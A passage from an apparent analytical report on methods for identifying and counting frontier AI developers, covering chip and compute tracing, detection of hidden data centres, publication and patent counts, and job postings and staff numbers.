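They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving about a million H100e unaccounted for, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. A single hidden cluster could not be much bigger than that, and would almost certainly be far smaller, because reaching that size would require one owner to hold all the missing chips in one place.

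Much of the remainder is in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued. Epoch AI suggests that compute outside the leading laboratories goes to smaller language-model companies, to firms running open-weight models, and to work on images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Other chips had been sold but not yet installed.

The remainder is much larger if computing power counts as accounted for only when both its owner and its building are known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier version of Epoch AI's database that located only 15% of the total, which would leave 17 million H100e with no known address. Coverage has since risen to 46%, mainly because Epoch AI looked harder, so a large remainder is weak evidence that anyone is hiding anything.

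Errors in the production estimate also matter, because a small percentage error in a large total can be as big as the remainder. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Nvidia's total is about 0.9 million H100e higher when chips are weighted by speed, nearly as much as the million that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also leaves out smaller chip makers and does not subtract retired chips.

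Sales records can also list the wrong owner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000 of these. Some of the smuggled chips may be among the 15.7 million that analysts believe they have traced. If so, the untraced remainder is too small to serve as a strict limit.

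Trade records can reveal some of this traffic. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese procurement records, customs data and company registers to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for only around 500 chips at $25,000 each. Such records are better for identifying routes and buyers than for measuring quantities.

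### What cloud providers can see

Tracing chips to their owners would miss an unknown developer that rents its compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, because the chips would be traced to its cloud provider.

The cloud provider knows much more, because it charges for chips by the hour and has to record how many the customer used, when, and who paid. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can also tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, mostly from non-confidential information they already have, without reading the customer's code or data. However, a provider does not see what its customer rents elsewhere, and the company named on a contract may not be the one that controls the project.

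Know-your-customer checks, which banks already carry out, are meant to identify who is renting compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, and only two would require compute providers to run these checks. Five include some form of reporting on compute use, which would let a regulator add up what one customer rents from several companies.

These proposals would regulate very small amounts of compute. One would start monitoring at 16 H100s. Two others would require licences at 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, or about 50 and 500 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed. Thousands of universities and businesses could exceed those levels, and a register of them all would be of little use for counting frontier developers. Reports on customers with more than 10,000 H100e would be more useful. The smallest of the five fleets that Epoch AI estimates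 had over 600,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so these reports would reveal a new competitor long before it caught up.

Reporting by cloud providers would not reveal a company or government that runs its own chips, as SpaceXAI mostly does. To detect such an organisation, observers still need to find its data centre.

### The odds of finding a secret project

How likely observers are to find a data centre depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can still detect most sites with 10,000 H100 equivalents, which each draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to conceal them. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Smaller sites use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

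Koopmanschap and Barten think observers cannot rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is based on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A secret project would need a site in this range to match the largest known training runs. At 40% utilisation and the H100's rated 8-bit speed, a 90-day run requires:

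- about 1,600 H100e for 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold
- about 16,000 H100e for 10^26 FLOP
- about 81,000 H100e for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the largest run known

A longer run would need proportionally fewer chips, while experiments before the final run would need more. A project at the frontier is still likely to be large enough to notice, but one that just passes the EU's threshold probably is not.

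Inspections can find smaller sites if there are enough of them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a covert training run in the United States spread over 130 small sites, among roughly 235,000 places that could host one. It finds that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130. The arithmetic is easy to check:

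inspections needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 130 ÷ 235,000) ≈ 5,400

That is 2,700 a year over the two years the run is assumed to last. One discovery is enough for a count of developers. But the estimate assumes that a treaty already covers declared data centres, that inspectors may enter any of the 235,000 places, and that they recognise what they are looking for. If these conditions are not met, the odds are unknown.

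The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records from Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. This assumes that two countries have an agreement and let each other's auditors in. The missing 1.5% of the 20.2 million H100e in the worked example would be about 300,000. That is less than a third of Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, but enough for several training runs of record size. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess and says that its members had different intuitions.

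### Scattered, shrinking and state projects

Developers may no longer need a single large site. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained models across several campuses, and expect more companies to do so as power becomes scarce. This makes it harder to tell which sites belong to one project, but each campus is still big enough to find.

Training on many small, scattered machines would be a more serious problem, but so far it has not come close to the frontier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. The same article cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

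Falling compute needs are a more serious problem for finding hidden sites. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and better chips fit that compute into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of enforcement, since tracking new chips from the factory works much the same at any scale. This affects a treaty against dangerous capabilities more than a count of frontier developers. Reaching last year's capabilities takes less and less compute, but a developer that wants to match the current leaders has to keep up with their growing stocks of chips, unless it finds much better methods.

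Undeclared projects are hardest to find when states run them, because states can deny access to their airspace, withhold electricity records and classify permits. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Some governments already generate that much power for military use, so civilian grid records could not rule out a data centre of that size. Even where records are available, a large, steady load could be a cryptocurrency mine rather than a data centre. The American government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts.

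Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concede that inspectors would struggle to find hidden sites with strong security. They recommend combining inspections with infrared images, news and social media, and records from the suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment. Scher and Thiergart add human sources, including whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews by international inspectors. These sources could help because even a secret project needs staff.

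## Counting by publications and patents

Scientists usually put their own and their employers' names on their papers, so the research literature shows who works on AI and where. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, uses these names to rank organisations. Such rankings worked best when companies published their main advances, as Google did in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The leading companies now hold back more of that work.

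### From papers to a ranking

Anyone making a bibliometric count has to decide which papers are about AI. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* uses a keyword-based search strategy. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, took all 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Stanford HAI uses a program that reads titles and abstracts and sorts them into 15,000 computer-science topics. The choice greatly affects the count, which for 2024 was about 12,000 papers at the five conferences and about 258,000 by Stanford HAI's method.

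Automatic subject labels can work well, at least for prominent papers. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), an Epoch AI study, used the labels in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. In a check of 128 company papers that introduced known machine-learning systems, the labels missed only three.

Cottier and colleagues had more trouble matching authors to organisations. OpenAlex listed papers by SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, under "Group Sense". It linked 81 papers to OpenAI, although 236 had the company's name in their affiliation text. It also credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of a famous image-recognition paper, because one of the authors had since joined the company. The researchers removed the reprint and added 82 missing papers by hand, which brought OpenAI's total to 163.

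Whoever does the counting must also decide which names to group as one organization. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which takes affiliations directly from conference papers, lists Microsoft Research Asia (612 papers) separately from Microsoft's other researchers (407 papers). A count by corporate group would combine them.

### Dividing the credit for a joint paper

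The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracked the AI papers, patents and staff of hundreds of companies. ETO's *Documentation* gives the example of a paper with two authors from Microsoft, one from the University of Texas and one from the drug company Pfizer. Suppose that this paper has 32 citations and that its first author is the one from Texas. The organisations' scores then depend on the rule:

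| Rule | Microsoft | University of Texas | Pfizer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by organisation | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| First author only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Citations, full counting | 32 | 32 | 32 | 96 |
| Citations, fractional by author | 16 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

ETO and Cottier et al. use full counting, which is simple but produces totals that exceed the number of papers. Stanford HAI applies the same rule to countries, and in its list of the 100 most cited papers for 2024, the ten leading countries and regions have 155 papers between them. Fractional counting is therefore better for calculating shares.

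Fractional counting may make little difference to comparisons between companies, because only 3.6% of the papers in the Epoch AI study had authors from more than one of the companies it covered. But that figure doesn't include collaborations with universities, and fractional counting would lower the score of any company that often writes papers with them.

Weighting by citations is meant to separate influential papers from routine ones, but the weights depend on the database. Cottier and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar, another catalogue, listed 4.2 times as many citations as OpenAlex for OpenAI's papers but only 1.6 times as many for IBM's. Switching from OpenAlex to Semantic Scholar would raise OpenAI's score relative to IBM's by a factor of about 2.6.

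### Rankings by papers and by models

The Epoch AI study covered 66,175 papers from 2010 to mid-2023. Google and Microsoft had the most papers and citations. Huawei came fourth by number of papers and Tencent sixth. The study doubled OpenAI's total, but OpenAI still came last of the 23 companies in the results.

A regulator who picked the companies with the most papers in 2023 would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of today's leading developers. OpenAI had carried out the largest known training run, for GPT-4. Anthropic was too new to appear in the publication data, although the estimated training compute of its Claude 2 was already more than half that of Google's PaLM 2.

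Citations per paper gave a better result. OpenAI's papers averaged 125 citations and DeepMind's 91, compared with 23 for Microsoft's. But SenseTime ranked above Microsoft in citations per author, and SenseTime is not among the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of the largest models.

Cottier and colleagues also tried a measure closer to frontier work. They identified the technical innovations used in the ten largest publicly documented language models and traced each to the company that introduced it. Google's innovations were the most widely adopted, and OpenAI's were adopted about a third as often. Repeating this for today's largest models would be difficult because their developers no longer document them in enough detail.

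The table lists the six companies with the most AI papers in ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* as of December 2024, alongside Stanford HAI's count of the notable models each released in 2025. ETO's figures cover ten years.

| Company | AI papers | AI patents | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 11,213 | 4,387 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 10,706 | 4,146 | Not among the 20 organisations listed |
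| IBM | 7,978 | 9,135 | Not listed |
| Tencent | 4,915 | 10,493 | Not listed |
| Huawei | 4,892 | 4,813 | Not listed |
| Alibaba | 4,316 | 2,164 | 11 |

Of the six companies, only Alphabet owns one of Epoch AI's five developers. OpenAI, which released the most notable models in 2025, is not in the table. A ten-year total favours old, large companies with broad research programmes, such as IBM. ETO's analysts chose the tracker's 691 companies themselves, so it could be used to rank known companies but not to find new ones. ETO last updated the data in October 2025 and closed the tracker in May 2026.

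Since the Epoch AI study, companies have fallen relative to universities in rankings by number of papers. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that companies dominated the early literature on large language models, but by 2024 the leaders included Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University, Nanyang Technological University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The number of papers by industry alone on Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers also fell, from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

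Model development has moved to companies. They produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, while universities working alone produced one. A ranking by papers now consists mostly of universities, few of which could afford a frontier training run.

### What the leading companies hold back

Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a laboratory restricting publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some papers and required researchers to obtain several approvals (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to an extract in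 Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher quoted there could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today.

These rules bias a count against the papers that would be the best evidence of frontier work. A laboratory that withholds its language-model research can keep its place in the rankings by publishing on biology or weather forecasting.

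The risk of losing staff may limit how secretive laboratories become. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's growing losses of staff to rivals coincided with its stricter publication rules. Researchers at Zeki, the data firm that measured the losses, think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish about them, because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

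Most AI start-ups barely appear in the scientific literature. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues searched for papers from 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at over $1 billion, and counted only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. They found 2,077, according to Xu Yue's Chinese newspaper article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper", 2026). OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

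Those figures understate how much companies disclose, because Ioannidis and colleagues did not count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that Big Tech can now attract citations and attention without publishing at the top conferences. A count limited to conferences will therefore miss more of these companies' work than it once did.

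The rest of the field has become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical conference papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. By contrast, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

### Developers that publish the details

Several Chinese developers disclose much more than their American rivals. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, gives the model's total size, the 37 billion parameters that are active for each token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of training data and the 2.788 million chip-hours that training took. With these figures, anyone can apply the usual rule for training compute:

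6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the EU's threshold, and no outsider had to guess to work it out.

Besides DeepSeek, Stanford HAI's chart of training-data sizes includes Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6, and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit.

Developers that release open-weight models have less to lose by publishing, since outsiders can study the models anyway. How much a developer publishes is therefore partly a business choice, and counting publications will overstate the standing of open developers relative to closed ones.

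### Late, missing and misattributed papers

Publication data arrive late. Stanford HAI's 2026 report has data on models for 2025 but on papers and patents only up to 2024. Peer review can take months or years, and databases add further delays. Cottier and colleagues found fewer papers than expected for 2021 and 2022 because one of OpenAlex's main sources had stopped updating. Such gaps affect young companies' counts most, because all their papers are recent.

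Language is another source of bias. Stanford HAI counts only English-language publications, and Cottier and colleagues warn that much Chinese AI research appears in places that OpenAlex does not cover. The papers OpenAlex does cover often lack the author's country. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of AI publications in 2024, more than twice China's share of 18%. The ranking of countries with similar shares could change if the missing affiliations are unevenly distributed.

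Author counts can be too high when one person has several entries in a database, and too low when several people with the same name share an entry. Cottier and colleagues removed about 2% of authors as apparent duplicates, but 3% to 6% for Chinese companies. They acknowledge that they may have removed some people who only shared a name with a colleague.

### Patents and legal strategy

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, in exchange for describing it publicly. Companies often file for the same invention in several countries, so ETO groups related filings into a "family" and counts each family once. It identifies AI patents by keywords and by the classification codes that patent offices assign.

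Publication and patent counts are a poor guide to frontier development. Stanford HAI's example patents cover a method for allocating computing resources, a system for mapping natural hazards, and a virtual-reality headset. All three use machine learning, but none requires a large general-purpose model.

Patent counts also reflect legal and commercial habits. IBM has more than twice as many AI patents as Alphabet in ETO's data, though few people would say its models are better. China accounted for 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12%, yet American patents received over half of all citations from later AI patents between 2010 and 2024. Stanford HAI urges caution with both measures, because patent standards differ between countries and inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

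AI companies have little reason to patent their main advances. The AI researcher Nur Ahmed told Xu that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to the ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, nobody has paid Google for it. A company that expects the same result is better off keeping its methods secret, and counts of papers and patents will then miss them.

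Patent data also lag further behind than data on papers. According to ETO, the latest three years of complete patent data usually cover a period three to six years in the past. In 2026, that period is roughly 2020 to 2023, when Anthropic and xAI were founded.

### Research groups without products

Papers can still reveal a serious project before it becomes well known. DeepSeek's first paper, from January 2024, described a model with 67 billion parameters and a dataset of two trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training it took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for Epoch AI's "large-scale" category, a year before R1 made the company famous. Someone could have noticed DeepSeek in time by checking new papers for large training runs, but not by ranking companies by their number of papers.

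Joint papers also show which universities and companies work together. They help identify the groups that new developers recruit from, and a company's links to state institutes that its website may not mention.

The most detailed use of papers is to reconstruct a laboratory's team from their author lists. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, collected the names on DeepSeek's first five papers and looked up each person's publications, citations and past employers in OpenAlex. They found 223 authors and call the 31 who worked on all five papers the "Key Team".

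Of the 201 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations, 111 had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one. A quarter of the authors who could be studied (53 of 211) had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes. These figures did not come from DeepSeek's own statements about its staff.

However, author lists can include people who are not researchers. The V3 report credits 197 people, but 30 of them worked only on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance, which leaves about 150 in research and engineering. The R1 paper names 18 core contributors among its 194 authors. OpenAI's system card for o1 lists 265 authors, so even a company that publishes few papers may name many of its staff in its technical documents. Each company decides whom to credit, so these totals are a poor basis for comparing the two.

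Some of the career histories look doubtful. The American institutions that OpenAlex links to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre, a fuel-cell manufacturer and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers. OpenAlex has probably merged some of these authors with other scientists of the same name, though a few may have had such careers.

Errors of this kind would add foreign affiliations that the engineers never had, so the share who have spent their whole careers in China may be higher than Zegart and Johnston found. They would also add other people's publications and citations, which weakens the study's other main finding, that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had assumed.

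The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The number of authors had grown to 356, and 31 people had worked on all seven papers. The share with careers only in China was almost unchanged, at 53.5%, but affiliations were known for only 271 of the 356. The total is cumulative, so it includes anyone who has left DeepSeek since their last paper. Counting those still there requires other records, such as staff profiles.

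## Counting by job postings and staff

Job postings show whom a developer wants to hire, and staff counts show how many people it employs. Even a secretive developer has to describe its vacancies well enough to attract the right applicants, so postings are frequent and detailed. Staff counts are infrequent and lack detail, and they come from occasional company statements, securities filings, press reports and profiles on professional networks such as LinkedIn.

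Job postings and staff data are better for judging a known organisation than for finding an unknown one, because someone has to know which organisation's careers page to check. Departures of senior researchers are a partial exception, since they can point to a company that doesn't have a careers page yet.

### Openings at the leading laboratories

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. At OpenAI and Anthropic, sales and related work had become the largest category.

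| Share of openings | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| of which helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

Total hiring at these companies therefore no longer tracks frontier research. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings. Based on the shares in the table, roughly 50 were in research and nearly 200 in sales. Doubling the research openings would have raised the total by only 7%.

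Totals are also hard to compare between companies because some developers have a parent company that sells their products. Google DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google's existing sales staff sell its Gemini models. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) left the AI teams of ByteDance and Alibaba out of their comparison of sales strategies for the same reason. They also left out DeepSeek, which is backed by the investment firm High-Flyer and had only one sales job among its 47 postings.

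### Sorting the roles

Anyone using job postings to count frontier developers has to classify the roles first, because many employers mention AI in postings for jobs that don't involve building it. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched several hundred thousand postings for nearly 600 AI-related keywords and had to analyse the text around each mention to separate jobs building AI from those that only mentioned it.

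CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* uses a text classifier trained on job postings that experts had labelled. Its definition of the workforce covers people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy models, people who build the software around them, and project managers who contribute directly to that work. This definition suits a study of the AI workforce, but it is too broad for counting frontier developers, because a firm that only adapts other companies' open-weight models would have many such jobs.

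A narrower class of jobs would include pretraining, reinforcement learning and running large training clusters. Anthropic, for example, was hiring for a team that builds environments where models practise new skills, and another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks. A company has little use for such teams unless it trains advanced models itself.

Infrastructure jobs are weaker evidence that a company is a frontier developer. *What frontier AI labs*, a classification of AI companies' openings, found the most model infrastructure jobs at CoreWeave, which rents chips to developers. Total openings would not have distinguished CoreWeave from a developer either. RocketList's *The AI Hiring Index* listed 213 openings at CoreWeave and 217 at xAI, which develops its own models.

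Limiting a search to senior researchers would create a different bias, because it would miss much of the hiring at Chinese developers. Wu and colleagues found that technical jobs at American laboratories required at least 5.5 years of experience on average, compared with 1.6 years at Chinese ones. Part of that gap comes from counting jobs for students and recent graduates as requiring no experience, but Chinese postings that gave a figure still required only 3.4 years on average.

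### Clues in single postings

A few specialised job postings can reveal more about a developer's plans than hundreds of general ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, were both planning for more compute. OpenAI's 21 chip openings show that it was trying to design its own hardware. Anthropic had no chip openings in March, but it was looking for engineers to oversee outside firms' data-centre designs and for three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts.

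Chinese postings contain similar clues, which are especially useful because Epoch AI has no estimates of individual Chinese developers' compute. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. Moonshot sought staff to buy cloud computing and procure data centres, and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, sought staff to help build its own data centres. ByteDance asked for experience with Nvidia's software in one posting and with Chinese chips in another. The postings identify developers whose compute someone should try to estimate, but they don't give the number of chips, and Wu and colleagues found nothing about how much computing the companies rent abroad.

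Safety job postings can also be informative. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic postings that name the exact harm the hire would guard against. Anthropic told Axios that it hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its models before release. A developer that recruits such experts probably expects its models to be capable enough to need this testing, but a less cautious developer might build equally dangerous models without posting such jobs.

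Many other postings are of little use for counting frontier developers. OpenAI had 15 openings for work on a consumer device that seems to include a camera, and DeepMind had nine in robotics. These openings are signs of ambition and money, but a company can build consumer devices or robots without training a frontier model.

### Keeping the postings after they disappear

An analyst cannot tell a sudden hiring drive from a permanent advertisement using a single snapshot of job postings. Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, called Frontier Lab Hiring. It shows when each job first appeared and when it was gone, and it preserves the text after the company deletes it. An analyst can then see whether ten chip jobs appeared in one week or accumulated over two years. The archive covers only two developers, both already on every list, so it can help track them but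 not find others.

FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a similar record by a job-alert service, shows how long some advertisements stay up. On 21 August 2026 OpenAI had 749 openings. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, and nine others for between 1.8 and 2.9 years. OpenAI probably uses some of these to collect applications continuously. FirstIn also grouped 55 jobs together as "filled or pulled", because an outsider cannot tell whether a job that disappears was filled or cancelled.

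Denain and Hutcheson point out that one posting may lead to one hire, ten or none. OpenAI's plans suggest that several hires per posting are common. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that the company intended to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. With about 700 openings, OpenAI would have to make about five hires per opening, unless it quickly replaced old postings with new ones.

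Counts of job openings vary by source. RocketList counted 952 at OpenAI in July, about 200 more than FirstIn found in August. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in openings, but a total can also be inflated by counting a job offered in several cities once for each city. To map Chinese AI jobs, Wu and colleagues divided each such posting equally among its cities, much as fractional counting divides the credit for a joint paper.

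### How many people each developer employs

The best recent figure is for Anthropic, which had to publish its headcount in its stock-market registration. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the numbers from the registration. Most other figures are older or less reliable.

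| Developer | Staff | Date | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6,000 | probably 2025 | Trade press |
| Anthropic | 5,300 | September 2026 | Securities filing |
| OpenAI | 4,500 | March 2026 | Press report |
| xAI | 900 | probably 2025 | Trade press |
| Mistral AI | 350 | probably 2025 | Trade press |
| DeepSeek | 160 | probably 2025 | Trade press |

The trade-press figures come from a ranking of AI companies by revenue per employee, which DataCentreNews UK and AI Spectrum India both reported. They may be unreliable, because the ranking gives Anthropic's annual revenue as $87 million, while Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) put it at $5 billion a year by July 2025. The DeepSeek figure is at least plausible, since the company credited about 150 researchers and engineers in its V3 report.

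Staff size is a poor test of who belongs at the frontier. The same ranking lists 2,400 people at Tempus AI, a medical technology company, 15 times as many as at DeepSeek. Any staff threshold low enough to include DeepSeek would also include many firms that have never trained a large model. Headcount was also a poor predictor of which developers would lead. In 2023 Anthropic had 300 employees and its Canadian rival Cohere had 275, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, but only Anthropic is among the five developers whose compute Epoch AI now estimates.

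Staff counts also go out of date quickly at companies that grow this fast. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi for The Information, put the company at more than 3,000 employees in November 2025. Palazzolo's July 2026 version put it at roughly 4,500, the same number as the press reports from March. It is more likely that this figure was old than that OpenAI had stopped growing in the middle of a plan to add 3,500 people, so the table does not show that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI. If OpenAI had hired at a steady pace towards its target, it would have had about 6,800 employees by the end of September.

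Epoch AI's company database records two dates for each staff count: the date the count describes and the date the source published it. To estimate current staff, Epoch AI assumes that a company has kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. This assumption is reasonable over a short gap but risky if the company's hiring plans change.

Commercial data firms publish more recent numbers, but these can be badly wrong. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 employees for June 2026, more than twice the press figure, and classes the organisation as a financial services company. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives 464 for December 2025, with an average salary of $75,500, which is hard to believe for OpenAI. The two entries differ by a factor of more than 20. Splitting one company between several legal names probably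 explains part of the gap, but it can't explain why the higher figure is well above the headcount OpenAI planned to reach six months later.

### Estimating the research staff

The most important figure for a count is the number of people working on frontier models, which developers rarely publish. Epoch AI tries to record full-time, permanent employees and leaves out part-time data contractors, but it does not separate researchers from other staff. For Google, it counts employees of DeepMind, the company's main AI division. OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople whose counterparts at Google may not work for DeepMind, so DeepMind's 6,000 employees probably represent a larger research effort than 6,000 at OpenAI would.

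Job postings allow a crude estimate of how many researchers a company employs. If Anthropic's staff had the same mix as its March openings, 12% of its 5,300 employees, or about 640, would be researchers. The same calculation for OpenAI gives 7% of 4,500, or about 315. Both estimates are probably too low, because the two companies employed many researchers before they began hiring salespeople on this scale, and because people the study would class as engineers do much of the frontier work.

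Smaller groups of specialists are hard to count even roughly. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Job titles don't help much, since many laboratories call nearly all their technical employees "Member of Technical Staff". FutureSearch, which forecasts how many senior researchers new laboratories will hire, found that this title doesn't indicate seniority either.

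### When senior researchers leave

Moves between laboratories show where experienced people think the best work is. A study by the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for either of them (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's staff then grew several-fold, so in this case these moves were a useful early sign of growth.

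Counts of individual moves are much less reliable, because most moves never reach the news. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) found 21 moves among eight laboratories between January 2025 and 24 August 2026. Three days later, Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) listed 33 moves among five laboratories. A search of fewer laboratories should have found fewer moves, so the first list must have missed many. Both counts are small compared with the thousands of people these companies employ.

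Staff departures are most useful for counting developers when several senior people leave the same laboratory within a few weeks and none joins a known rival. If one specialises in pretraining, another in reinforcement learning and a third in computing clusters, together they have most of the skills needed to train a large model. Several of OpenAI's senior staff left in this way before they announced Anthropic. Someone who notices such a group can look for a newly registered company, talks with investors or a large order for compute months before there is a model to test.

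Many such alarms will be false. Noam Shazeer, whose research at Google underpinned today's language models, left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, which is not among today's leading developers. He joined OpenAI, an existing developer, in June 2026, according to The Information. Some researchers leave to teach, rest or start businesses that use other companies' models.

Some laboratories pay departing staff not to work for a competitor, and FutureSearch expects this "garden leave" of six to 12 months to delay many visible start dates at new laboratories. A researcher with no visible new job may be waiting to join a known rival, so a group of unexplained departures justifies investigation, but not adding a developer to the list.

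### Hidden hiring and outsourced work

Some of the most important hiring is never advertised. In July 2025 Meta recruited at least six researchers from OpenAI, by Keenable's count, and companies usually approach people at that level directly. A secret project could recruit entirely through personal contacts, and a state could transfer staff from its existing institutes without posting any jobs.

Job postings also miss developers that nobody thought to check. Wu and colleagues mention Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that has built a model with 560 billion parameters. Meituan was not one of the six companies they studied, and they knew about its model from other sources. Professional-network profiles would help little in such cases because they cover China poorly. LinkedIn closed its last app for mainland China in 2023.

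Outsourcing distorts comparisons between visible developers. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had no dedicated jobs of this kind. Denain and Hutcheson think these three also use human labellers on a large scale, but hire them through contractors or less visibly. Two developers could therefore buy the same amount of labour and report very different numbers of staff.

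### Work that no longer needs staff

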